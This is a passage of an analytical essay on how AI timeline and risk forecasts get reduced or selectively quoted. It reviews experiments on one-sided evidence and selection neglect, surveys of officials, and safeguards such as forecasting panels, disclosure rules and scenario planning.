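People citing AI forecasts sometimes reduce a range to a single date. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) includes a table of AGI predictions that lists one expert's as "2027", citing AI 2027 and giving no indication of a spread. Critics do this too. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, had put the chance of AI killing everyone at above 10 per cent "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk quotes that sentence accurately but a few lines later describes it as the chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. Forecasters also do it in their own titles. The November update is called "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", but its authors' lowest estimate of the chance of expert-beating AI by then is 35 per cent.

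Forecasts lose their definitions and conditions when they are repeated. The AI Futures Project has separate dates for an automated coder, a superhuman researcher, an AI that beats top experts and full superintelligence, but in headlines all of these become "AGI" or the end of the world. Conditions are lost even more easily. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects estimates that insiders gave in September 2026. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance of extinction within three years at 70 per cent, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave a figure of about 50 per cent without specifying a period. When only the percentages are listed, the two look like estimates of the same thing.

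A forecaster who responds to evidence will move a predicted date both earlier and later, and one who never moves it is usually ignoring something. People also wrongly treat a revision as a refutation. When Kokotajlo moved his date later, opponents of regulation could quote the change as a retraction, and when he moved it earlier, supporters could quote it as a vindication. Revisions should be judged mainly by the reasons for them. The November change rested largely on one report about one company, so a reader who finds that report weak has a specific reason to discount the change.

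Finally, forecasters are mostly judged by their allies. Kokotajlo's earlier predictions were vouched for on Astral Codex Ten, the blog of Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027. Sacks supported his post with quotations from the investor Balaji Srinivasan, who shared his view, and Cowen called the replies to Sacks's post "rather unconvincing". Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario harshly, but they decided which predictions to count and how to average them, and sceptics have no comparable outside grade to consult.

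## Experiments on how people respond to one-sided forecasts

Advocacy groups presumably choose forecasts carefully because they expect the choice to change minds. Psychologists and economists have tested parts of that expectation. In the laboratory, people who see only selected evidence make large, predictable errors, even when they know how it was selected. In surveys, though, a single alarming forecast about AI often changes people's views very little.

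### Hearing one side of a court case

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, gave 137 students at San Jose State University short accounts of six legal disputes. In one, a drugstore manager had a union official arrested for trespassing after the official refused to stop talking to staff on the shop floor. Some students read a neutral summary and one side's arguments, while others read the summary and both sides' arguments. They estimated how many of 20 jurors who had read both sides had voted for the plaintiff, and gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true number.

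Students who read only one side's arguments were told repeatedly that the jurors had read both sides. The arguments added no facts to the summary, so these students could have guessed most of what the other side would say. They still corrected too little for what they hadn't read. Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments expected 12.3 votes for the plaintiff on average, those who had read only the defendant's expected 9.5, and those who had read both expected 11.3.

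Students who read only one side were also slightly more confident. Their ranges averaged 10.4 jurors wide, against 11.1 for students who had read everything, although the missing arguments should have made them less certain. Brenner and colleagues think confidence depends mostly on how consistent the available information is, and one side's story has no contradictions. The bias was largest when both sides had strong arguments and small when the jurors nearly all agreed. Disputes over when AGI will arrive are more like the evenly matched cases, since well-informed people differ by decades.

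In a later experiment, 203 students watched videos of actors delivering the closing arguments for two of the cases. The gap between students who had heard opposite sides was 4.9 jurors, compared with 3.6 for the same two cases on paper in the first experiment. Who the students were seems to have mattered at least as much as any advantage of speech over print, since Stanford students who read those two cases on paper differed by 7.1 jurors.

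Brenner and colleagues tested a remedy on the Stanford group. Before the 149 students estimated the vote, the researchers asked half of them whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger than the ones they had read. The question cut the gap from 7.1 jurors to 2.7. On average, students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker. They already had a fair idea of the other side's strength, but most didn't use it until asked.

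### Numbers that a computer hid

The students' errors in predicting jurors' votes could partly reflect how hard it is to imagine a lawyer's arguments. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, removed that difficulty by using random numbers. At a laboratory in Bonn, a computer drew six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. Participants estimated their average and earned more for accurate estimates.

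Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed every remaining number on the same side as the guess, adding numbers from the other side only if it needed them to reach three. It hid the rest. Participants had to pass a quiz on this rule before starting.

In one task, participants who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110, which average 130. Two numbers were hidden, and under the rule both had to be below 100, so each was 50, 70 or 90, or 70 on average. The best estimate of the average of all six numbers was therefore (520 + 140) / 6, or 110. The 74 people who faced this problem answered 119.4 on average. A control group of 38 saw the same four numbers plus a 70 in place of each hidden one, and answered 109.8 on average.

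Economists use the term "selection neglect" for the error of taking evidence at face value and ignoring how it was chosen. Enke measured it on a scale from 0, for someone who corrects fully, to 1, for someone who averages the visible numbers. Across eight tasks, the chosen numbers raised neglect by 0.4 to 0.6.

Few people made half a correction. About half of the participants followed a consistent method, and 87 per cent of those either corrected fully or didn't correct at all. Suppose a campaign tells a legislative committee that AGI will arrive in 2031, and the members know that this is the earliest of 20 published dates centred on 2040. If they behave like Enke's participants, some will settle on 2040 and others on 2031, and almost no member will believe the committee's average of 2035 or 2036.

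The arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle, since almost 80 per cent of participants got the right answer when Enke asked them directly for the expected average of ten numbers that were all above 100, or all below it. Another group saw numbers that the computer had picked at random, so there was no bias to correct for and the best guess for each hidden number was 100. Many still ignored the hidden numbers. Enke concludes that many people never think of them.

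People were more likely to overlook hidden numbers when the visible ones were harder to work with. Enke compared two groups in which every hidden number was a 70. One group saw easy numbers, such as four 130s, and the other saw awkward ones, such as 150, 104, 148 and 114. Neglect of the hidden numbers was about 0.25 to 0.3 lower in the group with easy numbers, although both groups needed to make the same correction for them. An official working through a page of accurate but complicated figures may similarly be less likely to wonder which figures are missing.

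As in the court cases, a reminder helped. When Enke added one line to the screen telling participants to pay attention to the numbers the computer hadn't shown them, average neglect fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10. People who had already done six tasks, and had learned the true average after each round, did no better than people new to the task. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants could revise their answers after seeing what two other people had put, but most kept their own.

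### Guessing what silence means

Enke's experiment used a computer with no motives, whereas *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) used a person with an interest in the outcome. A sender had private information and could disclose it or keep quiet, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender disclosed. The game tests the unraveling result from economic theory, in which senders end up disclosing everything because receivers assume the worst about silence.

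In the experiments, senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough when information was withheld, unless they had repeated feedback. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would react, and those who expected more lenient treatment withheld more. They withheld information because it benefited them. An advocacy group may leave out an unwelcome forecast for the same reason, and these results suggest that doing so would often work.

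Repeated feedback seems to have helped Jin and colleagues' receivers but made no difference to Enke's participants. One likely reason is that a receiver who guessed high and then learned that the sender had bad news could see at once that the sender had withheld it. Enke's participants learned only the true average and what they would have earned, so they had to work out for themselves that the hidden numbers had caused their error. Legislators are worse off than either group, because if a campaign quotes a forecast for 2035 at a hearing in 2026, they will wait nine years for any feedback.

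### Telling people when AI will take jobs

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults to test whether an earlier date makes a forecast more persuasive. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace people in jobs from software engineering to nursing, with each group given a different date: 2026, 2030 or 2060. A fourth group got no date. Everyone then estimated when their own and other people's jobs would be automated, and said how worried they were and which policies they supported.

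According to the abstract of UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs, and they did not raise support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for retraining. When Menon and Zhang pooled the three groups given a date, they found more concern about technological unemployment than in the group given no date, but no change in policy preferences.

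Only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found it more credible than a warning of imminent disruption, though they didn't measure credibility. The study tested three dates and several outcomes, so the one significant result could also be due to chance. AI has not replaced workers across that range of jobs, so the people who dismissed the 2026 date were right.

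A null result in a survey of this size doesn't rule out a modest effect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had 610 people. On a yes-or-no question with support near half, the difference between two groups that size has a margin of error of about 5.6 percentage points. The survey could easily miss a real shift of three or four points, which can be enough to decide a close referendum.

### Two accurate messages about AI and energy

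Other messages had much larger effects. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) tested messages on 2,142 US adults. Some read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8 per cent by 2050, and by 40 per cent if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does in a year, and that AI's total demand could grow to match that of a country such as the Netherlands. A control group read nothing.

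This comes closest to an experiment on selective use, because each of the two texts reported real published projections but left out the other side. The table shows each message's effect relative to the control group, on scales from −100 to 100.

| What people were asked about | After the positive message | After the negative message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
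| Stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (could be chance) | +5.4 |
| Subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8 (could be chance) | −10.5 |
| Their own future use of chatbots | −0.6 (could be chance) | −9.3 |

Readers of the two messages ended up 50 points apart on AI's environmental effect, but only about ten points apart on regulation. The negative message's effect on regulation was statistically significant only because Brodeur and colleagues tested for a change in the direction they had predicted. The usual test, which allows for a change either way, would just miss the conventional threshold. Support for subsidies changed more than support for regulation, perhaps because the positive message was about energy use in buildings, the subsidies' target.

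Nobody in the experiment read both messages. If the two effects added up, someone who read both would rate AI's environmental effect at about zero, not far from the control group's average of 8.5. This estimate is a guess, because the court cases suggest that people respond to two sides differently than to one.

Either message also lowered people's ratings of how well informed they were about AI and the environment, by roughly four to five points on a 100-point scale. Students who read only one side of the court cases were surer of their estimates, but the two results need not conflict. The students were rating the precision of a particular prediction, while someone who has just learned a surprising fact about electricity can reasonably feel that there is more to know.

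### Extinction headlines and letters from the future

Some critics of the AI industry argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this with 10,800 participants. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or stressed its benefits. They were much more concerned about immediate risks than about catastrophic ones, and the catastrophic headlines did not reduce their concern about immediate risks.

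This is good evidence that readers who worry about extinction don't stop worrying about biased hiring software. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a legislative committee has a limited number of hearing days, and a hearing on superintelligence can displace one on hiring software even if every member remains as worried about both as before.

*AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) describes a randomised test of a more personal kind of climate forecast. Of the 1,654 participants, some read an AI-written letter from a hypothetical person or child living in the future, and the rest read a factual climate report. The letters had little or no advantage over the report in increasing support for climate policy or willingness to give a bonus payment to a reforestation charity. Whether the letter came from the child or the person also made no detectable difference.

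A more elaborate method may make a risk feel nearer. In one experiment in *The As-If Machine* (2026), people spent about six minutes writing a story with an AI about how cuts to US science funding had affected them. In the story, their appointment with a medical specialist was 14 months away because the government had cut grants for training specialists. According to the paper's subtitle, such scenarios "make distant policy risks feel close". However, Menon and Zhang note that a larger body of research has found that feeling close to a risk doesn't necessarily increase support for policies to reduce it.

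### Why people can neglect selection and still barely move

Selection neglect is compatible with small survey effects. Someone who neglects selection doesn't account for how a forecast reached her, but how much it changes her belief still depends on what she already believed and how reliable she thinks forecasts are.

In a hypothetical example, a paralegal thinks AI will take over her job around 2050, give or take ten years. She reads a forecast of 2026, and it doesn't occur to her that a campaign picked it from a long list. But she expects forecasts to be off by about 30 years. With 10 and 30 years as the standard deviations, Bayes' rule gives the forecast a weight of 10² / (10² + 30²), or 0.1. She moves her estimate a tenth of the way from 2050 to 2026, to about the middle of 2047, so overlooking the campaign's selection shifts it by less than three years.

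Over the following year she reads ten press releases, each with a different forecast that gives 2026, and treats the forecasts as independent evidence. Their combined weight is 0.53, which moves her own estimate to about 2037. If campaigns picked all ten, she should have moved much less. Ignoring this selection causes a small error with one forecast and a much larger one with ten. The propagandist in the simulations by Weatherall and colleagues worked in the same way, sending policymakers a few misleading studies every round. Most survey experiments measure only the response to a first press release.

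The laboratory participants had far fewer prior beliefs to rely on. Those in Bonn had no opinion about the average of six random numbers, and the students had never heard of the drugstore case. The energy experiment falls in between because it was a survey, but on a subject where people had weak opinions. Its control group rated its own knowledge at about 49 out of 100 and was close to neutral on whether AI helps or harms the environment. Beliefs in that experiment changed a lot. People have firmer beliefs about their own jobs, and Menon and Zhang call those beliefs "stubborn".

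People's policy preferences change less than their beliefs because the preferences depend on more than a forecast. Someone can become convinced that AI will replace most office workers by 2030 and still oppose a universal basic income as too expensive or bad for people's character. When a message changes beliefs but not policy views, it may only be because people had other reasons for those views.

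An overly extreme forecast can also weaken the case. In experiments on two-sided disputes, a weak argument for one side often made people more confident in the other. This may partly explain why the 2026 date worried people no more than the 2060 one. If so, a campaign would do best with the most alarming forecast its audience still finds believable, which may not be the earliest.

The source of a message seems to matter little, at least among respectable sources. Brodeur and colleagues attributed each text to either a scientist's work or a news article, and the source affected only one of the outcomes they measured, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. But neither source had an obvious stake in the answer. Readers might react very differently to the same projection from a union or an AI company, which the experiment didn't test.

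Party labels could matter more in future if AI becomes a strongly polarising issue. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why it has not, although people widely expect AI to transform the labour market. Some research suggests that once an issue polarises, people follow their own party's politicians and pay less attention to the arguments. If that happened with AI, a forecast would persuade people mainly when a politician from their own party quoted it.

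### Officials and other decision-makers

Advocates most want to reach legislators, officials and their staff, but experimenters have mostly studied the general public. One exception is a field experiment by the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who worked with a think tank to email thousands of US state legislators about AI policy. Emails that told a story drew about as much engagement as emails that gave expert information. This helps explain why a scenario like *AI 2027* can compete with a table of probabilities for a legislator's time, though legislators can engage with an email without changing their minds.

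*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Managers make real decisions about AI, but the study concerns whether they delay its adoption at work, which is quite different from voting on a law.

The best figures on officials come from a survey rather than an experiment. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers of 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who thought governments should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans, and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The share expecting AI's overall effect over the rest of the century to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

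These changes are large for a single year and far too large to be sampling error. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, in November 2022, and a product that officials could try may have changed their views more than any forecast. But there were also many warnings in the spring of 2023, including the essay by Harari, Harris and Raskin about the 10 per cent chance of extinction. Hatz and colleagues can't separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings, because everyone in the second survey had lived through both.

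Officials could be easier or harder to influence than the public. In the same survey, 52 per cent felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 57 per cent thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. This suggests that many have weak opinions and little reason to look further, much like the readers of the energy messages. But officials deal with lobbyists all the time and may be quicker to ask what a press release has left out. State and federal legislators, whom Hatz and colleagues didn't survey, also have staff who can look up the full list of forecasts. Enke's results suggest that this helps only if someone thinks to check, and busy staff may not.

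### What paid, one-off experiments leave out

Surveys usually measure opinions minutes after people read a message. Brodeur and colleagues leave it to later research to determine how long the effects last and what repetition does. Menon and Zhang surveyed people only once, so they can't track changes in anyone's views. A 20-point effect may disappear by the following week, and a message with no visible effect on first reading could equally have one after a year of headlines.

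Participants also read more carefully than most people do. Brodeur and colleagues recruited theirs through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, at $0.75 each. They dropped the fastest 5 per cent in each group and anyone who couldn't say at the end what the study had been about. Outside an experiment, many people would read only the headline or scroll past it, so the measured effects are probably larger than the effect of one press release.

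Some participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and respond accordingly. This is especially worrying when one group reads a one-sided text and the control group reads nothing. *The As-If Machine* describes a way to reduce the problem. One comparison group read an existing story designed to encourage support for science, and another did the same kind of writing exercise on a subject unrelated to policy.

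An average can hide a forecast's effect on the few people who matter most. If a forecast persuaded one reader in a hundred to start a campaign or give money to one, each of Menon and Zhang's groups would have contained about six such people, and the average would hardly have changed. Political influence is even more concentrated. Vice-President Vance read *AI 2027*, but a survey of the public would count him as only one respondent.

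Laboratory experiments have a different weakness, because participants earn less when they are wrong. Enke's participants could expect to earn €6.33 from their estimates when the computer hid numbers, compared with €10.32 in the control group, and they still neglected selection. A legislator who accepts a forecast of 2031 loses nothing directly if 2040 was the better estimate, and may gain if the earlier date suits their party. Neglect could therefore be worse in politics than in the laboratory, and some of it may be deliberate.

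None of these experiments compared people shown one forecast picked from a list with people shown the whole list. Such an experiment would test selective use directly and cost little. Researchers could send one group of legislative staff a press release quoting the earliest of 20 AGI dates, a second group the same release with a note that the date was the earliest of 20, and a third group all 20 dates. Comparing the first two groups would show whether a reminder like Enke's works on people who read press releases as part of their job.

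## Rules for forecasters, advisers and public institutions

A campaign that quotes the earliest of 20 forecast dates has little reason to tell readers it is the earliest, so someone else has to. Rebuttals help, but Koomey's line-by-line answer to Mills reached Congress only after Mills had testified. Forecasters, advisers and public bodies usually handle a forecast before a rebuttal appears, but researchers have tested only a few of the safeguards they could use.

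### Clients who have already decided

The planning scholar Martin Wachs described a conflict facing the engineers, economists and planners who make forecasts for governments. The law and the public expect them to help officials choose between courses of action, but their clients often want a seemingly unbiased forecast that justifies a choice already made for political reasons. Wachs thought that many forecasters found this conflict deeply distressing, and that it led governments to pay for countless projects that honest calculations could not have justified.

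A forecaster can give in to this pressure without using a false number. Suppose a ministry wants a railway and hires a consultant to forecast its ridership. The forecast depends on five inputs, such as population growth and the price of petrol, and a reasonable person could set each high enough to add 10 per cent to it. Setting all five high adds 61 per cent (1.1⁵ = 1.61), although a reviewer would find nothing wrong with any one of them.

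Wachs wanted professions to give forecasters better ethical guidance. A forecaster who refuses to inflate a forecast can point to a code of ethics, and colleagues can use the code as grounds for a complaint against someone who inflates one. But the client can hire someone else, and anyone can forecast AGI without belonging to a profession.

Ascher (2005), in a review of research needs in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, describes a more specific idea from Weiss, who proposed a code under which analysts would label each statement as fact, mainstream opinion or minority opinion, using distinctions that lawyers make between kinds of evidence. Anyone who copied the 30 per cent estimate of job losses honestly would then include the label "minority opinion". The code is still only a proposal. The IPCC comes closest to it, because its authors follow common rules for describing uncertainty.

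### What forecasters can attach to a number

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, runs a survey that is an example of a well-documented forecast. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition lets readers see what the forecast covers when they compare it with another.

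The institute also published a range. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that before 2100 most of the survey's panel would agree that AGI existed. If that happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of about 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, so the chance reaches one half only around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of two separate answers. The institute's own heading said that most experts expected AGI before 2100, "with a median forecast that it will occur by 2050", which drops the condition. Readers can correct the heading only because the institute published the other figures.

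Dated revisions are useful when the same people answer the same question twice. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where electricity scores 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions) who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, shifts that a change in the panel's membership can't explain.

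Readers can also use dates to tell when a forecast has gone stale. The experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person up to 3.4 hours. Three days before the survey closed in May, METR reported a figure of 3.1 hours.

Published scores have had the most direct test. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

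The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individuals' forecasts, but individuals did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Accuracy on the 38 questions was also unrelated to people's views on the long-term risks. A campaign may therefore be right that its forecaster has the best record and still give a legislator almost no evidence about 2100.

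Disclosing who has paid advisers or forecasters can reveal a pattern that their votes or forecasts alone don't show. Pielke (2006), in *When Scientists Politicize Science*, cites a US drug advisory panel of 32 members, ten of whom had consulted for the makers of the painkillers under review. The ten voted 9 to 1 to keep Bextra on the market and 9 to 1 to let Vioxx return. The full panel backed Bextra by 17 to 13 and Vioxx by 17 to 15. Without the ten, it would have voted against both drugs, by 12 to 8 and 14 to 8. Journalists worked this out after the vote, from medical journals and other public records. The votes don't prove that money changed anyone's mind, because the companies may have hired people who already thought well of the drugs.

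A similar delay occurred in AI. OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, and had access to most of its problems and solutions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), reports that the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's score. Prompt disclosure would have let them decide whether to take part. Readers still would not have known which other results a company had left out, as the tobacco companies' signed advertisement of 1954 had already shown.

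### Advocates, brokers and stealth

Pielke distinguishes advisers by how they affect a decision-maker's options. An advocate narrows the options, often to one, while an honest broker sets out a wide range, explains the advantages and drawbacks of each, and leaves the decision-maker to choose. Given the twelve estimates of job losses, an advocate would recommend a tax on automation, while a broker would show all twelve and explain what each implied for the tax, for a retraining fund and for waiting another year.

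Pielke's example of advice going wrong involves a 2003 paper in the journal *Climate Research*, which argued that the twentieth-century climate was unexceptional compared with the past thousand years. Groups opposed to the Kyoto Protocol called it sound science, and groups in favour called it junk. Pielke was more troubled that many scientists' verdicts on the paper exactly matched their public positions on Kyoto. One prominent supporter of the treaty suggested to Congress that the paper must be bad because the editor who handled it had criticised the treaty. The editor of another journal, who opposed Kyoto and had published a second version of the paper, said, "I'm following my political agenda—a bit, anyway".

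Both sides judged the paper politically, but that doesn't mean they were equally wrong about it. The journal's new chief editor and several colleagues resigned over it, and the publisher conceded that the paper's evidence did not convincingly support its main claims. An official who noticed only that opinion had split along policy lines would have treated those claims as an open question and missed how weak the paper was.

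Pielke also argues, as Sarewitz does, that settling the facts doesn't settle the policy. In the dispute over Bjørn Lomborg's 2001 book *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, Lomborg and his critics disagreed about the state of the world's forests but agreed on what to do about them. On climate change, they largely agreed about the science but disagreed about the Kyoto Protocol. Pielke concludes that scientific panels should discuss policy options openly, because officials who get only facts will ask advocates what the facts mean.

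Nobody seems to have tested whether officials make better decisions with a broker who lays out the options than with two opposed advocates. No list of options is complete, so the broker has to choose which to include. A broker who leaves out a pause in AI development, or lists five versions of it, influences the decision while appearing neutral.

The fisheries scientist Robert Lackey objects to what he calls stealth advocacy. A scientist who writes that a dam has "degraded" a river, or that an ecosystem is in poor "health", implies that one state of the river or ecosystem is preferable to another. Most readers won't notice, because the words look technical. Lackey wants scientists to give policymakers facts and probabilities without such terms. Forecasters use similar terms, such as "business as usual" for RCP8.5 and "replaced" for workers whose tasks a chatbot rated as doable by a machine.

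Some readers who replied to Lackey's essay thought this asked too much. One, a lawyer who had spent 25 years as a fisheries biologist, wrote that everyone has a point of view and that advisers should state theirs. The lawyer also wanted advisers to say which parts of an analysis rest on assumptions and whether those assumptions suit them, but admitted that an adviser who does this alone is at a disadvantage against unscrupulous opponents. Another reader asked why only scientists should have this duty, since industry representatives never mention that their jobs depend on being believed.

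Nelson and Vucetich go further in *On Advocacy by Environmental Scientists*. They reviewed the published arguments on both sides and concluded that advocacy is nearly unavoidable, and that scientists have a duty as citizens to do it in a justified and transparent way. Part of this conclusion follows from their definition of advocacy, which includes assessing a policy and so makes Pielke's honest broker an advocate too. In response to the worry about lost credibility, they name scientists such as the biologist E. O. Wilson, who campaigned and stayed highly regarded. But these examples are a selected sample, since scientists who lost their credibility are less likely to be famous. Nelson and Vucetich also define scientific credibility as something only other scientists can judge, whereas a forecaster who advises a legislature needs the trust of people who can't check the work.

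The AI Futures Project advocated openly by publishing its call for a pause alongside its forecast. A legislator who disagrees with the pause can still use the forecast. That would be harder if the group had claimed to be neutral and its views had come out afterwards.

### Standing panels and tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute began its survey in the summer of 2025 and published the first results that November in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The institute plans to ask computer scientists, economists, people in the technology industry, superforecasters and members of the public for numerical forecasts every month for three years. Because it asks on a schedule and publishes the answers, readers have good reason to think they would have seen the results whatever they were, which is rarely the case with an advocacy group's press release.

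The ninth round, in May and June 2026, dealt with risk. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute gave the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. It gave separate estimates for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best people.

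| Progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A safety campaigner can accurately quote 10 per cent and an industry lobbyist 0.08 per cent, though the table at least puts the two numbers next to each other. The tenth round covered benefits, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the panel thought rapid progress could bring a ten-year rise in life expectancy. The institute released the two rounds separately, which makes it easy to cite only one.

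Even a careful panel makes mistakes when it summarises its own results. The first report said the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. The survey had asked what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress at the end of 2030. These are different quantities, because an expert who was certain that 23 per cent of the panel would choose "rapid" would also be certain that most of the panel would not. Outsiders noticed the error because the report printed the questions, and the institute corrected both the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the survey.

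In February 2026 the institute's blog announced that superforecasters expected AI to beat their own benchmark score by 2028, earlier than other experts expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) criticised the post for mentioning a debate about what this would mean without giving the reasons, which were in the full report. The benchmark compared AI with human forecasts from 2024, and many of its questions concerned weather, sport and financial data, which suit machines. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it had an interest in making this criticism, but the post did leave out the reasons.

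In *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the institute contrasted the panel's 2 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2050 with what it described as Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance of human extinction. Amodei had given that figure for things going "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. The institute has also received large grants from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that funds AI safety research. None of this makes the panel's figures unreliable, but it is a reason to check what the forecasters were asked before relying on a headline.

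Events are already overtaking some of the panel's forecasts. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that by 2040 AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of seven in mathematics. In November 2026 volunteers certified a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, that Levent Alpöge had found with Anthropic's Claude, as Linford (2026) recounts in *Open checking certifies a Riemann proof made with Claude*. One early success can't prove a 60 per cent forecast wrong, but together with the tournament results it suggests that experts have tended to expect too little of AI in mathematics.

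Tournaments, in which people compete on questions that resolve within months, have the strongest evidence behind them. Between 2011 and 2015 a US intelligence research agency paid for a competition on world events, and Sarma and colleagues cite it as proof that keeping score can identify people and methods that clearly beat the baseline. AI systems now compete too. In the latest round on the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professionals beat the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that this gap was well within chance. A year earlier it had been 20 points. The professionals and the AI systems answered the same questions at the same time, so Good Judgment's complaint about an old human baseline doesn't apply.

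Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A legislator's staff may soon be able to get a good independent forecast in an afternoon. But a lobby could just as cheaply ask the same system a question in fifty slightly different ways and publish the answer it liked, a form of biased production. Alexander also lists conditional questions among the unsolved problems. These matter most to officials, who want to know what will happen if they pass a bill.

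### Comparing models and preparing for several futures

In a joint model comparison, several teams run the same cases with the same inputs, and the organisers publish all the results. Energy and climate modellers have done this for decades. If three models of AI progress assumed the same growth in computing power and still gave dates of 2029, 2036 and 2050, readers would know that the difference came from the models' structure. They could also easily see when a group quoted only the 2029 result, because all three would be published together.

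Ascher notes that agreement between good models doesn't show that they are reliable, though disagreement does show uncertainty. Sarma and colleagues found that AGI forecasting has few independent models, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce the influential ones. Their proposal, which has not been put into practice, is to pay outsiders to reproduce these models and look for ways they could fail.

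The main advice to officials is to use AGI forecasts as defence planners use scenarios. Planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. Governments could plan for several AI futures, including one in which AGI arrives early, and first fund what would help in all of them, such as staff who can test AI systems.

Sarma and colleagues also want officials to set observable triggers for rethinking a plan, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. They warn against automatic triggers, because AI has already passed thresholds that once seemed remarkable without much change in policy, and people argue about what a threshold means once AI reaches it. They suggest basing safety rules on what AI can demonstrably do and job policies on effects in the labour market. Selectively chosen forecasts would then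 have less influence on policy. However, retraining programmes and unemployment insurance take years to build, so somebody still has to decide whether to start before those effects appear.

Nobody has tested the RAND approach on AI policy. It could fail if people quote a single scenario as a prediction, as they did with RCP8.5. The trigger for automated research also depends on data that AI companies keep private. A company that feared new rules could say that humans do most of its research, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this.

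The review discloses that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of its prose, and that the human team directed them and checked every citation. The team found no sign that the models' errors leaned one way. It also thanked commenters with very different expectations about AI, among them Daniel Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who argues that AI is a normal technology that will spread slowly.

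### International assessments

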